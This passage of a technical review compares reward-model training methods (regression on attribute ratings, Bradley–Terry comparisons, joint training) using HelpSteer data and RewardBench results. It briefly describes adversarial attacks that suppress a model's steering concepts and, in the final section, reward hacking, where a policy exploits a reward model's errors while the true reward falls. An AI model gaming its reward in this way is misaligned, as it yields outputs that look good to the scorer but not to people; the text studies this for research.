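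The separate channel made the larger difference under attack. The trained attacker suppressed a third of the concepts in the SteerLM-style model and almost none in Mancelle-3B. When attackers could optimise the model's numerical inputs directly instead of writing real words, the two Pythia baselines kept 33% to 42% of their concept scores, and Mancelle-3B kept at least 81%. But Mancelle-3B lost most of its steering when the attack could also write to additional vectors inside its layers.

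Mancelle-3B and Pythia also had different pretraining data and architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separate channel. It tests only SteerLM's prompt format, because the baseline had no regression model trained on human grades and used none of HelpSteer's attributes. Whether a hostile prompt can override `verbosity:1` in a model trained the original way remains untested.

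### Steering without fine-tuning

Activation steering changes a language model's internal vectors while it writes. Researchers find a direction that separates, for example, concise from wordy responses, and push the vectors along it. This needs no fine-tuning, but directions for different attributes interfere with each other. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one model the directions for "concise" and "expert" were partly opposed, so adding them together cancelled some of the effect. Its method combines the directions into one shared space and rotates the part of each vector that lies in this space towards the requested attributes, without changing its length.

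In one test, Ghasemi and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to be more helpful, more coherent and less verbose on 500 prompts. GPT-4o graded the responses from 0 to 4 using HelpSteer's definitions of the attributes.

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity (lower is better here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
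| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

MSRS and MAT-Steer, two earlier methods that learn how to combine attributes, trained on examples selected using HelpSteer's human ratings. Both lowered helpfulness and coherence, and MAT-Steer made responses longer although the request was for shorter ones. ORBIT took only questions from HelpSteer and found its steering directions by prompting the model to answer in contrasting ways. It shortened responses without reducing quality, but it gained only 0.2 points on verbosity, less than 0.1 on coherence and almost nothing on helpfulness.

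Here the researchers tested HelpSteer's data and rating scale, but not the SteerLM method. The poor results of the two learned methods are therefore little evidence about fine-tuning on attribute scores, which can change all of a model's weights. In SteerLM's own test, average length changed by a factor of nearly three, but that test used a different model and measure, so the two effects can't be compared directly.

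## Accuracy against Bradley–Terry models on the same data

Filtering, explaining and steering all rely on a fixed scale or on separate attributes, and a Bradley–Terry model guarantees neither. But many developers only need a model that ranks responses to the same prompt correctly, for example to choose DPO pairs or run reinforcement learning. For them, the choice between regression and Bradley–Terry training depends mostly on accuracy.

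### What a fair comparison needs

Leaderboards don't isolate the training method, because the models on them also differ in training data, size and base model. Wang and colleagues set three conditions for a matched comparison:

- Both reward models train on the same prompts and responses.
- Each model gets labels that annotators gave in the format it uses, so nobody converts grades into comparisons afterwards.
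- The labels are accurate enough that noise doesn't hide a difference between the methods.

A DPO experiment shows why the second condition matters. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on HelpSteer2 pairs, once with the annotators' stated preferences and once with the higher helpfulness grade deciding the preferred response. The first policy scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 52.8 on Arena Hard, and the second scored 32.6 and 47.7. This evidence is indirect because DPO uses no reward model, but it suggests that a comparison using preferences converted from grades would put Bradley–Terry models at a disadvantage.

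HelpSteer2-Preference was designed to meet all three conditions. Three to five annotators compared the two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt, choosing among six levels of preference or marking both responses as invalid. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three answers were still far apart, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero, meaning no clear preference. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation. Agreement between annotators (quadratic-weighted kappa) rose from 0.49 in the raw data to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness grades.

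The match is still imperfect. Annotators graded both responses just before comparing them, and their preferences have a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness grades. With labels this similar, a large difference in accuracy between the methods would be surprising.

The other problem is that the team dropped near-ties only from the comparison data, so the regression models train on about 20,300 responses and the Bradley–Terry models on about 13,500. A pair of equally good responses has no winner for the Bradley–Terry loss to learn from, but a regression model can still learn that both deserve a 3. But dropping near-ties also gives the Bradley–Terry models cleaner labels, so it is unclear which method benefits overall.

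### Three losses for comparisons

Each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference has a strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Write Δ for the gap r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues compared three losses:

regular: −log σ(Δ)

margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −m · log σ(Δ)

The regular loss does not use the strength of the preference. The margin loss, which Meta's researchers introduced for Llama 2, trains the model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' rewards when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, introduced by Wang and colleagues, has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times as often as a "slightly better" one.

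| Predicted gap Δ | Strength m | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The third and fourth rows show the main difference between the margin loss and the scaled loss. In the third, the model ranks the pair correctly, but the gap between its scores is too small for the annotators' strong preference. In the fourth, it ranks the pair wrongly, though the annotators' preference was slight. The margin loss penalises both errors equally, while the scaled loss penalises the wrong ranking more.

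Wang and colleagues suspect that such high losses on correct rankings push the model away from those rankings. But on any single pair, the margin loss pushes the chosen response's reward up relative to the rejected one's. A more likely problem is that some of the training goes toward widening gaps that already have the right sign, which doesn't help on a benchmark that only checks the order. The scaled loss may also help by giving the most weight to pairs with large differences, where annotators make fewer mistakes.

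### Results at 70 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues started every model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, used a batch size of 128 and tried the same three learning rates for each. They trained the regression models for two passes through the data but the Bradley–Terry models for only one, because a second pass led to overfitting and lower RewardBench scores.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
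|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, regular | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The best Bradley–Terry model scores 0.3 points below the best regression model and 0.3 points above the five-attribute regression model, which scores 92.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format and the training method matter little, as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels.

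A gap between two models' RewardBench scores is meaningful only if it is large relative to its standard error. That error is roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points, depending on how often the models fail on the same comparisons. This estimate treats each comparison as an independent draw, which gives a single score near 93 a standard error of about 0.5 points. RewardBench averages its categories, so the 456 comparisons in Chat-Hard count as much as the 1,431 in Reasoning, and Chat-Hard accounts for more than 60% of the variance in the score.

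By this estimate, the 0.3-point gap can't be distinguished from zero. Regression's 1.5-point lead over the regular Bradley–Terry loss is about two to three standard errors, so it probably isn't just luck in the choice of test questions.

Training adds further noise, which this estimate leaves out. Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds. They also tested up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the best score, which raises all the results somewhat. When they removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench and retrained their strongest model type, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The drop could come from removing those prompts, a tiny share of the data, or from retraining alone.

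The evidence that preference strength matters is also weak. The scaled loss beat the regular one by 1.2 points, but the margin loss, which also uses preference strength, did no better than the regular one. Wang and colleagues also adapted all three losses for DPO, and the resulting policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard. They still chose the scaled loss again for the Bradley–Terry models in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

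A Bradley–Terry model took about 8 hours to train on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 24 hours for a regression model. The regression models processed about three times as many responses, counting both passes.

### Forty smaller models

Ahrabian and colleagues ran the same comparison on their 40 chat models and got a very different result. They trained each regression model for two passes on HelpSteer2's five attributes, and each Bradley–Terry model for one pass on HelpSteer2-Preference with the regular loss. The table shows a selection of the RewardBench scores, including all three cases in which Bradley–Terry training won:

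| Base model | Regression | Bradley–Terry | Regression's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it | 88.1 | 72.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.5 | 76.1 | 10.4 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 85.9 | 57.7 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.2 | 68.7 | 14.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 78.9 | 54.5 | 24.4 |
| Phi-3-small-8k-instruct | 72.4 | 74.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 59.0 | 61.6 | −2.6 |
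| Falcon3-1B-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.8 | −0.9 |

Regression models were more accurate than Bradley–Terry models for 37 of the 40 base models. Their average lead across all 40 was 13 points, which is too large for sampling error to explain.

Two of the exceptions are very small models that did poorly with either method. The exception for Phi-3-small, which has 7.4 billion parameters, seems to be due to a poor regression model. That model scored 57.0 on Reasoning, while the regression model built on the smaller Phi-3-mini scored 83.6.

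Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that regression depends less on the quality of the base model than Bradley–Terry does. They say the gap between the two is much smaller for stronger models, such as gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B, and could close at 70 billion parameters, in line with Nvidia's result. Their scores don't support this trend. The gap averages 5 points for the nine models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and 16 points for the 21 models with more than 6 billion. It is above the overall average for gemma-2-9b-it and largest for Falcon3-10B, which has the third-best regression score.

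### Why the Bradley–Terry models did so badly

Some of these Bradley–Terry models seem to have learned almost nothing useful. In RewardBench's easy Chat category, where random guessing scores 50%, the Bradley–Terry versions of Falcon3-7B, Falcon3-10B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 50.6, 53.1 and 56.7, while their regression versions all scored above 94. The comparisons did not cause these low scores, because Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model scored 97.5 on Chat after training on the same dataset with the same loss.

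Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry training than with regression. The difference between the two losses may be one reason. A regression model has a fixed target, so the gradient shrinks as its prediction approaches the rating. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards widens, so a model can continue to lower it by memorising pairs and making its rewards more extreme. With only 6,766 pairs, that could happen quickly. Ahrabian and colleagues did not test this explanation, and an error in their training setup could have produced similar scores.

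The Bradley–Terry runs were also short. With batches of 64 pairs, one pass takes about 106 updates, and the learning rate rose during the first 20. The regression runs had about 635 updates. The shorter training could have hurt the smaller models, but Nvidia's comparison had a similar imbalance and a gap of only 1.5 points.

Leaving out preference strength explains little of the gap. At 70 billion parameters, the best way of using it gained 1.2 points.

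The regression models had one advantage from the comparison data, because the search on validation pairs set their five aggregation weights. But the Bradley–Terry models used the same 352 pairs to select among saved versions, and five weights can't carry much information. Even tuning the weights on RewardBench itself raised the score of Nvidia's largest model by only 1.0 point.

Other Bradley–Terry models of the same size score much higher. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B at 93.1 on RewardBench, compared with 68.7 for Ahrabian and colleagues' model with the same base. Malik and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model, based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2, where scores are usually about 20 points lower than on RewardBench.

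These models had more training data, about 80,000 pairs for Skywork, so their results don't show what 6,766 pairs can achieve. The matched experiment in *Poolwise*, with 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, is a closer comparison, although it used a different test set. Regression led by only 1.3 points in within-prompt accuracy at 1.7 billion parameters, even though the pairs were converted from grades, which should have hurt the Bradley–Terry model.

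The 40-model study is therefore good evidence that Bradley–Terry training on a few thousand pairs can easily go wrong, but weak evidence that a properly trained Bradley–Terry model is much less accurate than a regression model. The risk of training going wrong still gives a developer with a small dataset and little computing power for tuning a reason to prefer regression.

The Bradley–Terry loss may not be the best way to learn from comparisons. Sun and colleagues trained their proposed classifier and a Bradley–Terry model on prompts from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, with preference labels from an existing reward model. The classifier generally did better over five random seeds. They also got better reward models by comparing responses to different prompts, whereas the usual comparison datasets, including HelpSteer2-Preference, compare responses to the same prompt. Neither experiment involved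 regression on ratings.

### Policies trained with each kind of reward

Benchmark accuracy is only a partial guide to how useful a reward model is in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used PPO to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with two of their reward models:

| Policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
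| PPO with the regression reward | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 1,506 |
| PPO with the Bradley–Terry reward | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |

The regression reward produced a policy that did worse on Arena Hard than the model it started from, and 9.3 points worse than the policy trained with the Bradley–Terry reward. But the two reward models differ in much more than their loss:

- The regression model is the HelpSteer2 model from June 2024, built on the purely pretrained Llama 3 70B. The Bradley–Terry model is built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a better starting point for reward modelling.
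- The Bradley–Terry model learned from both HelpSteer2's grades and the new comparisons, because its training began from a finished regression model. The other model had only the grades.
- Their RewardBench scores are 94.1 and 88.8, a much wider gap than between the matched models.

The Bradley–Terry reward model, unlike the regression model, also shared its base model with the policy. Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between the two base models was very harmful in PPO, even within the Llama 3.1 family, so it may have put the regression reward at a disadvantage here.

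PPO with the regression reward made the policy's answers shorter, while PPO with the Bradley–Terry reward made them longer. The extra length may have helped the Bradley–Terry policy on MT-Bench and Arena Hard. But that policy also leads by 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, so length can't fully explain its advantage.

Wang and colleagues had two closely matched reward models, the helpfulness regression model at 93.0 and the scaled Bradley–Terry model at 92.7. Running PPO with each would have isolated the effect of the training method much better, but they don't report such a test. Their recommendation of Bradley–Terry models for RLHF is based on benchmark accuracy, and the model behind that recommendation was first trained as a regression model.

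The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of reward model. With the same Bradley–Terry reward, REINFORCE reached 85.0 on Arena Hard, 26.4 points higher than PPO.

A test with human judges also shows no clear advantage for either kind of reward model. LMArena runs a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. In its paper *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, nine reward models each chose preferred responses from the same pool of 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set of choices with DPO and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

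| Reward model used for DPO | Kind | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Attribute ratings and gating | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Bradley–Terry | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Bradley–Terry | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Attribute ratings | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Of these four reward models, only ArmoRM's choices produced a score above the untrained policy's 1178. The best of the nine reward models reached 1216. The two models trained on attribute ratings differ more from each other than the larger one differs from the Skywork models. Base models and training data also varied, so the votes can't isolate the effect of the loss. They do show the limits of RewardBench as a guide, since ArmoRM did best of the four despite having the lowest RewardBench score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024),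 the paper on the same benchmark, reports that RewardBench scores among top models correlate negatively with RLHF results.

### Which models lead RewardBench 2

The results that Malik and colleagues report for RewardBench 2 include both kinds of reward model, as well as language models that act as judges:

| Model | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Bradley–Terry | 84.1 |
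| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Language model as judge | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Bradley–Terry | 78.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Quantile regression | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Bradley–Terry | 75.8 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Regression with uncertainty | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Bradley–Terry | 73.1 |

Scores have risen since. *Skill-RM* reported 85.0 in 2026, and Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, lists a score of 92.1. The judges in the table are also 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better. Wizwand still ranks a Bradley–Terry model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series first on several other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench.

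The older models are close together. QRM's 27-billion-parameter version is 0.9 points ahead of the Skywork model of the same size, and URM is 0.8 points ahead of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ranks on the original RewardBench from September 2025, which show a similar picture. The 27-billion-parameter QRM and Skywork models ranked third and fourth. At 8 billion parameters, Skywork, QRM and URM ranked 11th, 12th and 13th, and ArmoRM ranked 24th. These comparisons are not independent tests of the two methods, because Lou and colleagues built URM by training a Skywork model further on HelpSteer2.

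The second Skywork series pulled ahead with far more data. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang, first author of the HelpSteer papers, points out that these models use the plain Bradley–Terry loss and an ordinary linear head. Earlier reward models typically trained on fewer than 100,000 examples, whereas the largest run in the new series used 40 million. People can't label that many pairs, so the Skywork team had them label the most informative ones, then trained a reward model on those labels to label the rest.

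The two Skywork models based on Llama 3.1 8B give a rough estimate of the effect of training data. The first was trained on about 80,000 pairs and scored 73.1, while the second was trained on about 26 million and scored 84.1, a gain of 11 points. Even the 3-billion-parameter model in the newer series scored 74.7, higher than the older 8-billion-parameter model.

Careful data selection contributed alongside data volume, according to Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who developed the series. The base model matters too, since the version built on Qwen3 8B scored 5.7 points lower than the Llama version after training on the same data.

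Part of the gain on some benchmarks may also come from overfitting to them. Zhilin Wang tested this on 154 JudgeBench questions with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. He removed the instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't affect which answer is correct. The accuracy of the model trained on 40 million examples fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while that of the model trained on 26 million fell only from 74.7% to 70.1%. The first-generation models scored 53% to 54% after the same change, so most of the improvement over them remained. Overfitting is less likely on RewardBench 2, which is newer and uses mostly unpublished prompts, but the Skywork team has not released the training data needed to be sure.

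Regression has not been tested at a comparable scale. UltraFeedback, one of the largest collections of attribute grades, covers about 256,000 responses, and HelpSteer2 covers about 21,000. Skywork's lead over the regression models therefore probably comes more from the amount and selection of its data than from the Bradley–Terry loss.

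## Training with ratings and comparisons together

A developer who has both ratings and comparisons can train on one and then the other, or give one language model two heads and train both at once.

### Regression first, then comparisons

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues took their finished helpfulness regression model and trained it further on the comparisons. It has a single output, like a Bradley–Terry model, so they could keep the same head. The table gives the RewardBench scores for each Bradley–Terry loss:

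| Loss | Starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Starting from the regression model helped with every loss. But that model already scored 93.0 on RewardBench before any training on comparisons, and only training with the scaled loss improved on this. The 0.7-point gain is about one standard error for a difference between two models on that benchmark, and it comes from a single training run.

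Wang and colleagues suggest that the regression model is a better starting point because an untrained head gives arbitrary scores and a high initial loss. They compare training in this order to the usual practice of supervised fine-tuning before preference training.

Training on the comparisons also moves the rewards off the 0-to-4 scale, so a developer who wants to filter by an absolute threshold has to keep the regression model as well.

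Wang and colleagues then changed one part of the recipe at a time, except that the fourth row below includes the change in the third:

| Recipe | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry on the comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, with pairs derived from HelpSteer2's grades | 92.9 |
| The same, keeping comparisons on which annotators disagreed widely | 92.7 |
| Also using all annotations, not the three most similar | 92.3 |
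| Scaled Bradley–Terry first, then regression on helpfulness | 92.2 |

The derived pairs add no information to the regression model's training data, and training on them left its score almost unchanged (92.9 against 93.0). This suggests that the gain to 93.7 came from the annotators' new judgements rather than the change of loss. The gain also depended on careful filtering, since the model did slightly worse than regression alone when trained with the noisier comparisons.

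The reverse order scored 0.8 points below regression alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the Bradley–Terry rewards, which can run from about −35 to 5. If a response has a reward of −15 and a helpfulness grade of 3, the squared error is 324, compared with 9 for an untrained head that predicts 0. The first updates may therefore do more to correct the scale than to improve the ranking. The quoted range comes from their best model, which was trained in the other order, so the model in this test may have had a different range.

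If the scale is the problem, a new head should solve it. In their uncertainty experiments, Lou and colleagues also took models trained on comparisons and trained them on ratings, using new heads because they needed to predict five attributes. Training with plain squared error improved one of their two starting models but slightly worsened the other, which had already been trained on HelpSteer2 data. Regression after Bradley–Terry training can therefore work, at least when the ratings are new to the model.

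### Extrapolating the weights

Wang and colleagues raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1 without further training, using a method called ExPO. It treats the change in the model's weights during the second stage as a direction of improvement and moves further along it:

new weights = regression weights + f · (Bradley–Terry weights − regression weights)

With f = 1, the result is the trained Bradley–Terry model. Wang and colleagues chose f = 1.52. If a weight rose from 0.200 to 0.210 in the second stage, extrapolating with this factor gives 0.2152.

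They tried factors from 1.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, then in steps of 0.01 around the best one, for a total of 28 models. They don't say which data they used to choose among these models. If they used RewardBench, as they did to choose among saved versions, some of the 0.4-point gain is probably luck. The Reasoning score rose from 96.7 to 98.1 and Safety from 94.3 to 95.1, while Chat fell from 98.0 to 97.5.

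Nvidia released this model as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. On 1 October 2024 it ranked first among more than 140 reward models on RewardBench.

### Two heads on one language model

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, one language model has two linear heads. The preference head produces a single reward r_s and learns from comparisons. The attribute head produces a score ŝ_k for each attribute and learns from ratings s_k. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, each averaged over its own dataset:

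loss = −log σ(r_s(x, y_c) − r_s(x, y_r)) + Σ_k (ŝ_k(x′, y′) − s_k)²

The rated response y′ and its prompt x′ don't have to appear among the comparisons. The heads affect each other only through the shared language model, which both losses update. Zhang and colleagues expect the ratings to make the model represent separate aspects of quality, which the preference head can then use. They also expect the comparisons, which are easier to collect, to make up for the small number of high-quality ratings.

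Either head can supply the reward, or a developer can average their outputs. Each option needs only one pass through the language model, while separate reward models would need two.

### What the two theorems establish

Theorem 1 concerns r_m, the average of the attribute scores. It states that for every response

r_m(x, y) ≥ c · r_s(x, y) − ε

where c and ε are constants. A high preference score then guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The theorem has four assumptions:

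- The language model's vectors have a limited length.
- The vectors vary in every direction, so that no entry is an exact combination of the others.
- Attribute ratings, taken together, don't fall as the preference score rises.
- Both heads have reached the best possible fit on unlimited data.

The guarantee only sets a lower bound on the attribute average, so the two heads can still rank responses in opposite orders. For example, if c is 0.5 and ε is 1, a response with a preference score of 4 must have an attribute average of at least 1, and one with a preference score of 2 must have an average of at least 0. The first could average 1.2 and the second 3.

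How useful the bound is depends on the size of ε, which Zhang and colleagues don't estimate. When the vectors have limited length, both scores are limited too, so an inequality of this form always holds for a large enough ε. In the proof, ε grows as the variation in the least variable direction shrinks. Zhang and colleagues also remark that the vectors have more dimensions than the data need, which suggests that this variation is very small and ε is very large.

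The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared loss on the grounds that both give weights in the same direction, which isn't true in general. And it takes the language model's vectors as given, so the same bound would apply to two heads fitted separately on a frozen model. The bound therefore can't show that joint training improves the vectors.

According to Theorem 2, with enough data, joint training gives both heads a lower mean squared error than training each alone. The argument uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Ratings and comparisons both provide information about the shared parameters, so combining them increases the total information and reduces random error in the estimates.

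The theorem assumes that one setting of the shared parameters is right for both tasks. In practice, the tasks can compete for the model's limited capacity, so training on one can harm the other. The theorem also assumes that each label is a true score plus Gaussian noise, which doesn't describe a comparison. A Bradley–Terry loss leaves each prompt's reward offset undetermined, so the squared error of the rewards isn't well defined until the offset is fixed.

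Lemma 1 also connects squared error to ranking by limiting the average error in a predicted preference probability to ¼ · √(2 · MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the rewards. For example, an MSE of 0.5 allows an average error of up to 25 percentage points. Lowering the MSE lowers this limit, but the actual error can be anywhere below it. The theorems therefore explain how joint training could help, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

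### Each head against training alone

Zhang and colleagues trained on 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. They paired the larger set with UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings and the smaller one with HelpSteer2's human ratings. The base models were Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, both already tuned to follow instructions. The RewardBench scores were:

| Base model and ratings | Preference head, alone | Preference head, joint | Attribute head, alone | Attribute head, joint |
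|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training improved the preference head by 3.5 to 9.3 points and the attribute head by 4.4 to 13.9. The results were stable when Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the regression loss. The attribute head fell slightly below its baseline only at a weight of 0.01, and the preference head only at a weight of 10.

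GRM, an earlier method, gets most of the preference head's gain without attribute labels by training a Bradley–Terry model to generate text as well. Its best version came within 0.3 to 1.5 points of the joint model in all four settings.

The attribute baselines are too weak to measure the benefit of joint training reliably. Gemma 2B scored barely above chance with UltraFeedback's ratings, and Mistral 7B scored 66.0 with HelpSteer2's. Ahrabian and colleagues, who searched over learning rates and aggregation weights, trained a slightly newer version of Mistral 7B on the same HelpSteer2 ratings and reached 78.9, only 1.0 point below the joint model.

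Part of the difference probably comes from how the scores are combined. Zhang and colleagues average the joint model's attribute scores with equal weights, so complexity and verbosity count as much as correctness. When they replaced the average with a gating network trained on comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter joint model rose from 79.9 to 89.0. This 9.1-point gain is two thirds the size of the largest gain in the table. They don't report a score for the separately trained attribute model with the same network.

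The score of 89.0 is also the basis for their claim that a 7-billion-parameter model can outperform one with 70 billion. The larger model, Nvidia's from June 2024, scored 88.8, a difference well within the margin of error. Nvidia's later 70-billion-parameter model, which uses five attributes, scored 92.4.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on HelpSteer2 and Skywork's 80,000 comparisons. Its attribute head, with gating, scored 90.4. Skywork's own Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same base model and about the same number of comparisons, scored 93.1. Joint training therefore offered no advantage here over a well-trained Bradley–Terry model for a developer who only needs rankings.

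In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested joint training without new labels. They derived comparisons from HelpSteer2's attribute scores and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on both. Adding the comparisons raised the attribute head's score from 51.3 to 56.8, whereas derived pairs had added nothing to Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model. But 51.3 is close to chance, and Ahrabian and colleagues got 59.0 from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The comparison loss may therefore have made up for poor regression training.

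The effect of joint training on the attribute scores is clearer. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can recognise small errors and ignore style. On its pairs with matching styles, a separately trained attribute model scored the correct response only 0.08 higher on helpfulness on average, in normalised units. Joint training raised this lead to 0.43. The variance of the difference in predicted complexity, which should be near zero for such pairs, fell from 1.29 to 0.11. The joint model was therefore less likely to choose a response because of a style difference that did not exist.

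### Prompts unlike the training data

A reward model can do well on prompts like those it trained on and fail on others. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma 2B's preference head on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons and on two unfamiliar sets, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and comparisons of answers to MT-Bench questions. The joint models used HelpSteer2's ratings in both settings.

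| Comparisons and method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000, Bradley–Terry alone | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000, three models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000, GRM | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| 400,000, joint | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| 40,000, Bradley–Terry alone | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000, three models combined | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000, GRM | 71.3 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
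| 40,000, joint | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |

Joint training beat plain Bradley–Terry training on every test set. The gain was much larger on HHH-Alignment than on familiar prompts, but the gain on MT-Bench was not. GRM and the combined models performed about equally well on MT-Bench.

The joint models were also trained on HelpSteer2's prompts and responses, and the others were not. Some of the gain on unfamiliar prompts may therefore come from more varied text rather than from the attribute grades. Training the Bradley–Terry model on pairs derived from HelpSteer2 would have separated the two effects.

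### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Suppose a reward model is accurate on most responses but greatly overrates a few. With two samples, best-of-n will probably not encounter an overrated response, but with 400 it may well encounter one, which it will then choose. PPO can do more damage because it changes the policy to produce such responses more often.

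To check whether a policy is exploiting errors in its reward model, researchers compare two scores during optimisation. The proxy reward comes from that reward model, and the gold reward comes from a more reliable model that stands in for human judgement. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors.

Zhang and colleagues used Gemma 2B as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Unified-Feedback as the gold reward. For best-of-n, they measured how hard they were optimising by the KL divergence from ordinary sampling:

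KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0 for a single response and about 5 for n = 405. The PPO experiments used 20,000 Unified-Feedback prompts and set the usual penalty on this divergence to zero, which makes reward hacking more likely than in normal practice.

In the familiar setting, the reward models had also trained on Unified-Feedback. With the plain Bradley–Terry reward, PPO first raised the gold reward and then lowered it while the proxy reward kept rising. GRM followed the same pattern after a faster start. With the joint model's preference head, the gold reward rose throughout. In best-of-n with Gemma-based reward models, the gold reward fell for plain Bradley–Terry, levelled off for GRM and kept rising for the joint model.

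In the unfamiliar setting, the reward models were trained on Skywork's comparisons, but the prompts still came from Unified-Feedback. Zhang and colleagues used only HelpSteer2 responses that also appeared in Skywork's data, so the ratings added labels but no new text. This makes the experiment a better test of the attribute grades than the accuracy comparison above. With Gemma-based reward models, GRM's gold reward rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n. ODIN, which separates quality from length, showed the opposite pattern. The joint model's gold reward rose under both.

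Zhang and colleagues also averaged the rewards of separate Bradley–Terry and attribute models. This worked better than GRM and ODIN, but under best-of-n it did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone, probably because the attribute model was so weak. The joint model's preference head alone did about as well as the average of its two heads, so the ratings can help through the shared language model even if the developer ignores the attribute scores after training.

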